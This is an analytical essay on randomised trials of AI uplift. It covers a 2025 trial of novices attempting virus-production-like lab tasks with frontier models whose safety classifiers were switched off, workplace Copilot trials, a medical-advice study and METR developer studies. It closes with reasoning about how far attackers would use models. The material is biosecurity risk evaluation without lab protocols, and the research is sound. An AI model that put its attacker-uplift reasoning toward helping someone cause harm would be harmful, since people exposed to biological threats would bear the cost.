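In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use AI models, and they were no more likely than the rest to complete the main sequence of tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the research non-profit that ran the trial, calls it the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology. The result surprised many experts. One possible explanation is that participants used the models too little, and the published information is enough to test at least part of it.

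### Thirty-nine sessions

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The trial offered them 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone and without technical instruction, so they had to find out which protocols and equipment they needed.

The 76 people in the control arm had the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. The 77 in the access arm also had the frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. They could switch between models, and they got GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended. Before randomisation, everyone took a four-hour course on using AI, so the trial estimates the effect of giving a changing collection of models to people with a little training.

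The main outcome was completing all three "core" tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Hong and colleagues chose a treatment policy estimand, so the main results estimate the effect of access.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
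| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

Every interval includes zero. The researchers had planned for the completion rate of the core sequence to rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, but far fewer people finished it than they expected. They estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

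After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues decided to fit a statistical model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences in participants' skill. The model estimates that access multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), higher than the observed ratio of 0.79 because the model also uses data from the tasks on which the access arm did better. Active Site gives this second interval, rounded to "0.69x to 2.4x", as its best estimate for the average novice, but only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without.

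People with access to AI also tended to get further within each task. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people with access than without it completed the step, and those with access succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. The step results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, since anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three. But the pattern suggests that access helped somewhat.

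### What the per-protocol analysis left out

Hong and colleagues also report results for a per-protocol set of 128 people, 64 in each arm. In this set, the cell-culture result was 79.7% in the AI arm and 62.5% in the control arm. The difference rises from 13.6 to 17.2 points, and the P value falls from 0.059 to 0.025, below the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both P values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

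To enter the set that produced the 17.2 points, a participant had to "engage" with the study's tools at least once and either attend at least 35 sessions or finish all five tasks early. A web search or attendance at a training event counted as engagement, so someone in the access arm who attended enough sessions could have qualified without opening a chatbot in the eight weeks. The 17.2 points therefore don't isolate the effect of using the models.

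The published figures also show who dropped out of the comparison. Hong and colleagues do not report the figures marked "calculated" in this table and below, which are derived from the trial's published numbers.

| Successes at cell culture | Access arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone randomised (calculated from the percentages) | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 |
| Per-protocol set | 51 of 64 | 40 of 64 |
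| People left out (calculated) | 2 of 13 | 2 of 12 |

The access arm had 11 more successes than the other arm in both analyses (calculated). Leaving out 25 people, nearly all of whom had failed, made the same lead a larger percentage because there were fewer participants. The smaller P value does not reflect any additional successes with AI.

The larger figure, 17 points, is still a fair estimate of the effect of access among people who persist for eight weeks, if the same kinds of people kept coming in each arm. Attendance was almost the same in the two arms (83% and 84% qualified for the per-protocol set, calculated). The 17-point figure may be a better guide to a committed attacker than 13.6 points, but it is still an effect of access, not of use. The per-protocol analysis also leaves the main result unchanged, because all nine people who completed the core sequence were in the per-protocol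 set (calculated).

### Two people never opened a model

Of the 77 people in the access arm, 75 used the models. The other two withdrew within 48 hours of the start without opening them. If any use counts, the share of users was 97.4%, so dividing the effect of access by that share barely changes it. For cell culture, the effect of use is 13.9 points (calculated), against 13.6 for access.

Adjusting for contamination raises the estimate a little more. In the exit survey, two people in the control arm reported using AI once and two reported using it occasionally, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Another 65 said they never had, and seven gave no answer. Counting the four as users lowers the difference in use to 92.1% and raises the estimate to 14.7 points (calculated). If all seven who didn't answer had also used AI, the estimate would be 16.4 points (calculated). These calculations surely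 overstate the effect of contamination, because they treat someone who asked a chatbot one question as having had the same help as someone with eight weeks of access.

For the core sequence, the estimated effect of access is negative, and it stays negative when divided to estimate the effect of use. Counting the four control participants who used AI, the effect of use is −1.5 percentage points, with an interval from about −11 to 7.5 (calculated). A cruder check gives the same impression. If both people who left in the first 48 hours had stayed, used AI and completed the core sequence, the access arm would have had six successes out of 77, or 7.8%, compared with 6.6% in the control arm (calculated).

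So people ignoring the models altogether can't explain the null result.

### Heavy and light users

Light use is harder to rule out, because participants' totals over the whole study ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million. Some of the low totals may belong to people who left early, and average use wasn't especially light, at about 23 prompts a day, or one every ten minutes of a four-hour session (calculated). Participants used the models more than any single website, although participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

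Image upload is the clearest example of a feature that many participants didn't use. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the access arm never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Participants had heard of image tools, because the training covered them with generic examples. The 40% figure may be too high, because Claude's data exports didn't include files and so images sent to Claude weren't counted. Claude accounted for about a quarter of all tokens.

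The researchers then tested whether heavier users did better at cell culture. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much use varied between people) in tokens per session was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (interval 0.71 to 2.73). The same increase for images was associated with odds 0.95 times as high (0.59 to 1.52). Hong and colleagues conclude that this "argues against a simple dose-response relationship".

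The token result seems to be only weak evidence against a dose-response relationship. Suppose a participant with average use succeeds 68.8% of the time, the rate for the access arm as a whole. With an odds ratio of 1.39, a lighter user, one standard deviation below average, would succeed 61% of the time, and a heavier user, one standard deviation above, 75% (calculated). That 14-point gap is about as large as the whole effect of access. The interval is wide enough that the heavier user could do anywhere from 15 points worse to 41 points better than the lighter one (calculated).

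A rough calculation suggests that the token result is close to what a simple dose-response relationship would produce. The odds of success at cell culture were 53 to 24 with access and 42 to 34 without, so access multiplied the odds by 1.79 (calculated). In a simple relationship, the odds would start at the control arm's level at zero tokens, and every token would multiply them by the same small amount. The odds ratio per standard deviation of tokens would then be about 1.79 if average use were one standard deviation above zero, and about 1.34 if it were two (calculated). The observed ratio, 1.39, lies between these values.

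None of this shows that more use caused more success, because participants chose how much to use the models. The token count also covers whole sessions, so a participant who spent most of her messages on cloning counts as a heavy user in the analysis of cell culture. Success at cell culture let participants move on to virus production, which gave them something new to ask about. In the control arm, each standard deviation increase in YouTube searches was associated with 1.62 times the odds of success (0.99 to 2.67). The videos may have helped, or more motivated participants may have searched more, and the same two explanations are possible for token use.

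### If only half the arm used the models in earnest

Light use could have made the measured effect smaller than the effect of serious use. As an extreme case, suppose that only half of the access arm used the models seriously and that lighter use had no effect. The effect on cell culture among the serious users would then be 13.6 divided by 0.5, or about 27 points, with an interval from about −4 to 56 (calculated).

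The table gives figures calculated the same way for other shares. They don't account for the small amount of AI use in the control arm. The last column also assumes that, without AI, serious users would have done as well as everyone else.

| Share of the access arm using AI in earnest | Cell culture, estimated effect | Core sequence, upper limit | Typical task, upper limit of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
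| 97% (any use) | 14 points | 7 points | 2.7 times |
| 75% | 18 points | 9 points | 3.2 times |
| 60% | 23 points | 12 points | 3.7 times |
| 50% | 27 points | 14 points | 4.2 times |
| 25% | 54 points | 28 points | 7.5 times |

The last row is hard to believe for cell culture. If serious users would have succeeded 55% of the time without AI, as the control arm did, AI could raise their success rate by at most 45 percentage points. Leaving chance aside, serious users would have to make up at least 30% of the access arm to produce the observed difference (calculated).

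The 27-point figure is too high if lighter users also gained, as with any strict definition of use. The true figure would be about 14 points if everyone who used the models gained equally. But if a few careless questions led to bad advice that set lighter users back, the serious users could have gained more than 27 points.

For the core sequence, the upper limit on the effect matters more than the estimate. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 forecasters and experts before the results came out. Their median forecasts were that 12% of the control arm and 27% of the access arm would complete the core sequence, a gap of 15 points. The trial's planners had assumed a gap of 21.6 points. Even if only half the access arm used AI seriously, the upper limit for those people is just under 14 points, which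 is below both figures. The limit would reach 15 points only if serious users made up 46% or less of the access arm, and 21.6 points only if they made up 32% or less (calculated).

The results are much less reassuring when expressed as ratios. The claimed upper limit on the likely effect for a typical task is 2.62 times, but it rises to 4.2 times for serious users if they made up half the arm.

### Whether more skill would have helped

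Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, discusses this problem in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. He writes that the result of a trial like this depends on both what the models can do and how well participants can use them, and that many participants may be slow to learn. Other people can also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. The trial may therefore underestimate what the models could do in practice, though Righetti doesn't claim to know that it does. About the missing images, he says only that more data would be needed to tell whether uploading them helps.

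The trial allows one test of the skill explanation that doesn't depend on comparing people by how much they used AI. Participants began the trial with different amounts of AI experience, and randomisation placed both experienced and inexperienced people in each arm. If a lack of skill held people back, access should have helped the experienced participants more.

The trial of 153 people gave no clear evidence that access helped more experienced participants more. In cell culture, each additional standard deviation of self-reported experience multiplied the odds ratio for the effect of access by 0.57 (interval 0.28 to 1.16). Access multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 at average experience, but would have made almost no difference one standard deviation above the average. Even at the upper end of the interval, the odds ratio at that higher level of experience would be only about 2.1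 (calculated).

This is evidence against the idea that practised users got far more out of the models, but it is far from conclusive. Hong and colleagues ran several subgroup tests and treat them all as exploratory. A student who reports a lot of experience may have used chatbots mainly for essays, which is little preparation for troubleshooting an experiment. In the control arm, which worked without AI, the more experienced participants also did somewhat better than the less experienced ones, so experienced users may have had less to gain. A trial that trained one group of participants for weeks could still find a much larger effect.

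### Bad advice and newer models

The models may also have made so little difference because they gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio conclude from the errors in participants' chats that tacit knowledge (hands-on know-how that is hard to get from text) wasn't the only barrier.

The results by task fit this explanation. For cell culture, participants got usable step-by-step instructions from the models, and the access arm did better than the control arm. For cloning, the models often gave wrong answers. The access arm requested its first materials sooner than the control arm but did not request the right ones any sooner, and slightly fewer of its participants succeeded. Heavier use of the same models might have widened the gap on cell culture without helping with cloning, and a person has to succeed at both to complete the core sequence.

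Rodriguez and colleagues also compare the advice of mid-2025 and 2026 models, and find that the newer models' advice is more accurate. This is the closest there is to a follow-up with newer models, but it tests only the advice and has no new laboratory participants. Still, the effect of using AI could be quite different in a repeat of the trial, even if participants used it exactly as much as in 2025.

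After learning the results, the forecasters expected little change. Their median prediction was that 7% of the access arm would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. They also became slightly less worried about biological risk in general. Parry and colleagues report that, of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. A small revision seems about right, because the trial provides a fair amount of evidence about giving novices access and much less about what a practised user could do.

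Other routes to the same outcome need their own evidence. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that a novice could use AI to design an experiment and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. This would remove most of the difficulties with hands-on work that participants faced in 2025. The 1.4-fold figure refers to success on a whole task, but the commentary wrongly describes it as an improvement in progress from step to step.

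Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study. The first study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti would like such trials to run about every six months, and says that adding another model is fairly cheap once participants have been recruited.

A repeat of the same size would probably leave the same questions open. If 5% of the control arm and 7% of the access arm completed the core sequence, a trial would need about 3,000 people per arm for a 90% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test. Detecting a cell culture difference as large as the one in 2025 with the same probability would take about 270 per arm (calculated). Recording tokens separately for each task would cost far less than recruiting more people, and would show whether participants used the models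 on the tasks where they failed. To learn whether better use would have changed the result, though, the researchers would need to randomise something that improves use, such as the "stronger and more frequent" training that Hong and colleagues suggest.

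## Other trials in which access and effective use differed

Almost everyone who had access to a model in the 2025 laboratory trial used one. Use is often lower in workplace trials. When companies give randomly chosen employees an AI tool and let them work as usual, many ignore it for months, so the effect of access can be much smaller than the effect of use.

### Two reminders at Microsoft

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three trials of GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. Companies ran the trials themselves to help decide whether to adopt the tool. The main outcome was the number of pull requests (finished pieces of work submitted for review) a developer completed each week.

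Microsoft began a trial of Copilot in September 2022 with 1,746 developers and emailed about half of them an invitation to sign up. Only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and very few had the tool until February 2023, when two reminders raised adoption to 42.5% within two weeks. By then, developers in the control arm had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for Copilot too, so Microsoft ended the trial in April, earlier than planned.

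Accenture did more to encourage adoption. It invited 61% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia, offered them a training session, and asked managers to encourage them. Adoption levelled off at just over 60%. The third company, an unnamed electronics manufacturer, invited 3,054 developers in random order without any encouragement, and all of them had access within six weeks.

Cui and colleagues count a developer as an adopter from the first time she uses Copilot, even if she later stops. In the early months at Microsoft, they counted anyone who signed up, because the company had no detailed records of use. This broad definition avoids exaggerating the effect of use by ignoring light users, but the estimate averages over people who tried the tool once and people who relied on it. The researchers registered the study after the trials took place, so the registration isn't evidence that they chose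 the definition before seeing the results.

The table compares the two effects over the weeks before the control arms got access. The intervals and the last column are calculated from the published estimates.

| Company | Effect of access on pull requests (95% interval) | Effect of adoption (95% interval) | Average difference in adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 29 weeks | +3.9% (−4 to 11) | +22.2% (−21 to 65) | 18 points |
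| Accenture, 21 weeks | +9.4% (−10 to 28) | +18.7% (−19 to 56) | 50 points |
| Both combined | +4.7% (−2 to 12) | +20.2% (−8 to 48) | |

When use grows during a trial, the difference in use between the arms has to cover the same weeks as the outcome. By the end of the 29 weeks at Microsoft, 44.2% of the access arm had adopted Copilot, but most of these developers adopted late, so use in the two arms differed by an average of only 18 percentage points over the whole period. Dividing 3.9% by 44.2% instead of by that average would give an effect of about 9%, less than half the estimate in the table.

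The bottom row has no figure for adoption because its two estimates weight the companies differently. Each gives more weight to the company with the more precise result, so Microsoft has about 86% of the weight in the combined effect of access but 43% in the combined effect of adoption (calculated). Dividing the first effect by the second therefore doesn't give the take-up of any real group.

The study is better known for a larger estimate, a 26.1% increase among adopters, with an interval from about 6% to 46%. This estimate adds the third company and the weeks after the control arms got access, and gives more weight to the weeks when adoption differed most between the arms. The weighting improves precision, but Cui and colleagues note that it also changes what is being estimated if Copilot helped more in some months than in others. The third company supplied 62% of the developers but about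 6% of the weight (calculated), because its arms differed only briefly.

Cui and colleagues also estimated Copilot's effect without using random assignment, by comparing how developers' output changed after they adopted it with how other developers' output changed over the same weeks. These estimates were 7.6% at Microsoft and 52.7% at Accenture, compared with 27.4% and 17.9% from the weighted estimates that used random assignment. The estimates are too noisy for a firm conclusion, but they give no reason to think that the bias from not using random assignment always runs in the same direction.

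A much larger observational study, *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), has a similar problem. It followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks and compared each engineer's output across weeks. Engineers completed an estimated 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest Copilot weeks than in weeks without it, for the same measured coding effort. This comparison controls for lasting differences in skill, but not for changes in the type of work from week to week. Some weeks may bring many small, routine jobs, which would raise both Copilot use and the number of pull requests.

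Accenture abandoned another trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. The researchers had no data on who had used Copilot, so they made cautious guesses about adoption and estimated an effect of −39%, with a standard error of 37 points. Including this trial lowers the headline figure from 26.1% to 21.3%.

Cui and colleagues say that a manager who plans to offer Copilot without requiring it may want to know the effect of access. But they warn against forecasting later adoption from the early rates, because adoption was rising quickly. If 70% of a company's developers adopted the tool and gained as much as the trials' adopters, output would rise by about 18%, not 5%.

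Readers can easily lose track of which effect a figure describes. Lobentanzer reports gains of 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture for "developers assigned to Copilot". These figures match neither column of the table above, probably because they come from an earlier version of the analysis.

### Email and meetings

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which summarises meetings and drafts emails and documents. Half of the 7,137 workers, at 66 large firms, received a licence. About 90% of those with a licence used the tool at least once in six months, but the average worker used it in only 41% of weeks. The share using it each week fell from a peak of 55% at the start to about 37% in the last two months.

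Workers had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email, and access reduced this by 1.3 hours. Dillon and colleagues estimated that use reduced it by 3.6 hours, defining a user as someone who used the tool in at least half of the weeks. The ratio of the two estimates implies that the share of regular users was about 36 percentage points higher in the access arm than in the control arm, where a few people had obtained licences anyway.

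Dillon and colleagues present the 3.6 hours as the effect of regular use, but the figure is too high if less frequent users also saved time. The same problem affects any strict definition of use. Counting everyone who used the tool at all as a user gives about 1.4 hours. If regular users saved at least as much time as occasional users, and neither group lost time on average, the saving for regular users lies between 1.4 and 3.6 hours. For example, if occasional users saved one hour each, regular users saved about 2.1 hours.

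Greater use didn't always come with a larger effect. Workers used Copilot most in video meetings, but the time they spent in meetings hardly changed. The researchers suggest that workers can change how they handle email on their own but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. Few of those colleagues had Copilot, so these results may not predict the effect of giving it to a whole company.

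It also matters whether use is counted by physician or by visit. In the trial of AI note-taking tools described earlier, physicians who were given a tool used it in only about a third of visits. According to Lobentanzer, one tool reduced time spent on notes by 9.5% and the other by 1.7%, with an interval for the second from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase. If the second tool affected only the visits in which physicians used it, and those visits were typical, a 9.4% reduction overall could reflect a saving of around 30% in each of those visits (calculated). The trial therefore estimates what a hospital would gain by buying the tool for physicians like these, but it rules out much less about the tool's effect when used.

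### Novices who did worse than their models

In the trial of computer-based biology problems by Zhang and colleagues, 93.5% of the novices with access reported using the models for research, and the gain was large, though high take-up doesn't guarantee that people get much out of a model. The abstract says novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without, but this figure is an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half.

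Models working alone often scored higher than novices who had access to them. On a test of molecular biology, novices with access scored 25.3%, experts without AI scored 32.5%, and models alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, novices with access scored 42.2% and models alone scored 60.5%. A novice who simply copied a good model's answers would have scored higher than the average participant with access.

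That strategy was harder than it sounds, because participants could choose among several models and didn't know which was best. Researchers can pick out the highest-scoring model because they already have the results. The gap also closed on some tests. On a test about human pathogens, novices with access scored 41.3%, and the models averaged 41.1%. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. However, some of that exam's questions were available online in full, and a few participants found them, so the researchers ended data collection on that exam early.

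Participants seem to have been poor judges of where the models helped. Only 12% named error detection as the most useful kind of help, but access raised the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error by an estimated 37 percentage points. Participants most often chose explanations, but access didn't measurably change how often they explained things for themselves. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but participants chose how much to defer, so this can't show that more deference would have helped the others.

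Participants' confidence also did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time with the models and 35% without.

One task, a long virology planning exercise, showed no uplift. Participants scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Both arms received the key research paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this left the models with less to add. Errors in the instructions and some refusals also affected the task, so this explanation is a guess.

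### A diagnosis lost in conversation

The gap was wider in an Oxford-led trial of medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios. Each participant had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as wait, see a doctor or call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control arm that could use any source they liked.

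On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, respectively, which was no better than the control arm.

The chats help explain the difference. Participants often left out symptoms that mattered, and the models' replies mixed good suggestions with bad ones. Even when a model named the right condition, participants didn't always include it in their answers. In the test of the models alone, the researchers supplied the whole scenario at once. Real patients don't have a written summary of their case, so the 94.9% partly reflects how well someone else had already described the problem.

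### Why a complier effect leaves this gap

Dividing the effect of access by the difference in use corrects for people not using the model, but not for people using it poorly. In the 100-person example, people succeed 10% of the time without the model and 30% with it. Suppose the model working alone succeeds 80% of the time. Dividing the 12-point effect of access by 0.60 still gives 20 points, the difference between 10% and 30%, which doesn't reflect the model's 80% success rate.

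The complier effect is an average over people who used the model as they actually used it, including when they asked vague questions or ignored good answers. Using the model more skilfully is a different treatment, and the trial didn't randomly assign anyone to it. In the medical trial, the effect of access was no better than zero, and dividing it by the share of participants who used the model can't make it positive, whatever that share was.

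Counting only people who "used the model effectively", meaning that they described every symptom and followed the correct advice, doesn't solve the problem. That definition comes close to counting only people who succeeded. Like any definition that is too strict, it also violates the exclusion restriction, because a clumsy conversation can change someone's answer even though it doesn't count as use.

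The score a model gets alone also doesn't measure the missing effect, because it shows that the right answer was available but not how many people could learn to get it or how long they would take. A randomised arm with coaching, as described earlier, would provide better evidence on both.

### Developers who thought they were faster

METR ran the 2025 trial mentioned earlier, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. The 16 participants worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer was allowed to use AI, rather than assigning each programmer to one arm.

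Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, but according to Lobentanzer, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Outside experts had predicted even larger reductions in task time, with economists predicting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The 19% slowdown is the effect of being allowed to use AI, since developers could still do an allowed task without it. If they did so on one allowed task in five, and permission had an effect only when they used AI, the slowdown on the tasks where they used it would have been about 24%. Correcting for non-use makes the estimated slowdown larger, but can't turn it into a speed-up.

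The trial is a reason not to assume that people use AI only where it helps them. These developers had years of experience and cared about the projects, but they couldn't tell from doing the work whether the tool saved time. If a survey had asked them about uplift, they would have reported a substantial benefit.

### The tasks that never entered the trial

METR began a larger experiment of the same kind in August 2025 and ran into a different problem, which it described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Among those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

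METR's raw estimates were an 18% reduction in time for developers from the first trial and a 4% reduction for new recruits. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. METR considered the data unreliable and thought the true speed-up was probably larger. It had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who joined. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made their time on any single task hard to measure.

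An example shows how held-back tasks distort the result. A developer might have ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would halve the time on five of them and make no difference to the other five, so it would save 25% of her time overall. To be sure of having AI for the tasks where it helps, she keeps back four of those five and submits the remaining six tasks to the trial. The trial then estimates a saving of about 8%.

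Randomisation alone decided which of the six tasks allowed AI, and the estimate is correct for those six. The selection happened earlier, when she decided which tasks to submit. An instrumental-variable analysis can correct for what people do after assignment, but not for the absence of tasks that were never submitted, so the estimate would still be 8% even with perfect records of AI use.

A list of the held-back tasks would help a little. If researchers knew that four of the ten tasks were missing and assumed that AI wouldn't have slowed work on those four, they could conclude that the saving over all ten was between 5% and 45%. Reporting that wide range would be more honest than reporting only the 8%. It would be better to have developers commit to a full list of upcoming tasks before they learn that some will be done without AI, although many might refuse.

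Other trials lost people in the same way. In the Microsoft 365 experiment, a worker who joined had a 50% chance of getting a licence. According to a companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), most firms therefore kept their highest-priority workers out of it. Dillon and colleagues note that firms may also have picked workers who seemed likely to be enthusiastic, so the direction of the selection bias is unclear. An uplift trial faces the same risk when it advertises for volunteers who must accept a one-in-two chance of eight weeks without AI. People whose way of working depends on chatbots are probably the least likely to sign up.

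### The trials compared

| Trial | What chance decided | How much people used AI | Effect of access | Effect of use, or the nearest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot at Microsoft (Cui and colleagues) | Who got an invitation | 44% adopted within 29 weeks | 3.9% more pull requests | 22% more among adopters |
| GitHub Copilot at Accenture (Cui and colleagues) | Who got an invitation and training | 62% adopted within 21 weeks | 9.4% more pull requests | 19% more among adopters |
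| Microsoft 365 Copilot (Dillon and colleagues) | Who got a licence | 90% at least once, in 41% of weeks on average | 1.3 fewer hours of email a week | 3.6 fewer hours for regular users, if occasional use did nothing |
| Biology questions (Zhang and colleagues) | Who had models on the coding tasks; a fixed order decided on the written ones | Nearly everyone | Accuracy up from about 5% to over 17% | Models alone often scored higher |
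| Medical advice (Bean and colleagues) | Which model people used, if any | The AI arms worked with an assigned model | No gain | Models alone found a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, people using them in under 34.5% |
| Developers, early 2025 (METR) | Which tasks allowed AI | Optional on each allowed task | Tasks took 19% longer | Developers believed they were 20% faster |
| Developers, from August 2025 (METR) | Which submitted tasks allowed AI | Optional on each allowed task | 18% less time for returning developers, 4% less for new ones | Unknown for the tasks that developers held back |

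### From employees to attackers

None of these take-up figures can be assumed to apply to people who want to cause harm. Much of the early non-use at Microsoft seems to have been due to inattention. Adoption rose fivefold after two reminders, though ChatGPT's release in the meantime may explain some of the increase. Someone looking for help with an attack doesn't need to be reminded that chatbots exist.

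Take-up also depends heavily on the setting. In the Microsoft 365 trial, workers used Copilot in 75% of weeks at the firm with the highest use and in 6.3% at the firm with the lowest, although they all had the same product. The firm a worker belonged to explained 26% of the variation in use, more than twice as much as the worker's previous work patterns. It is unclear whether any of these firms' rates would apply to a terrorist cell.

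These rates also go out of date quickly. Almost nobody in Microsoft's control arm had Copilot before April 2023, but 64% had adopted it by January 2024.

Evidence that people use a model poorly is probably more relevant to attackers than evidence that people don't use it. A determined person will open a chatbot and keep asking questions, but may still not know which symptom to mention or which answer is wrong. The developers in METR's trial were motivated and expert, and they still misjudged how much the tool was helping them. A novice working in secret, with nobody to check his results, could easily do worse.

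But the participants in the medical trial had little at stake and no reason to practise. An attacker could spend months learning how to use the model effectively. For a task done entirely on a computer, he could also realistically let the model do it alone. The model's score when working alone may then be a better guide to what he could achieve than the average score of volunteers who used it. For laboratory work, he would still have to carry out the model's advice himself, so a high score on written questions is a much weaker guide.

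An analyst who has to estimate what share of attackers would use the model should therefore give a range and explain it. That range doesn't include uncertainty about how well attackers would use the model, which the analyst has to add separately. The trials with the best records of use suggest that this uncertainty may be larger than the uncertainty about whether attackers would use the model at all.
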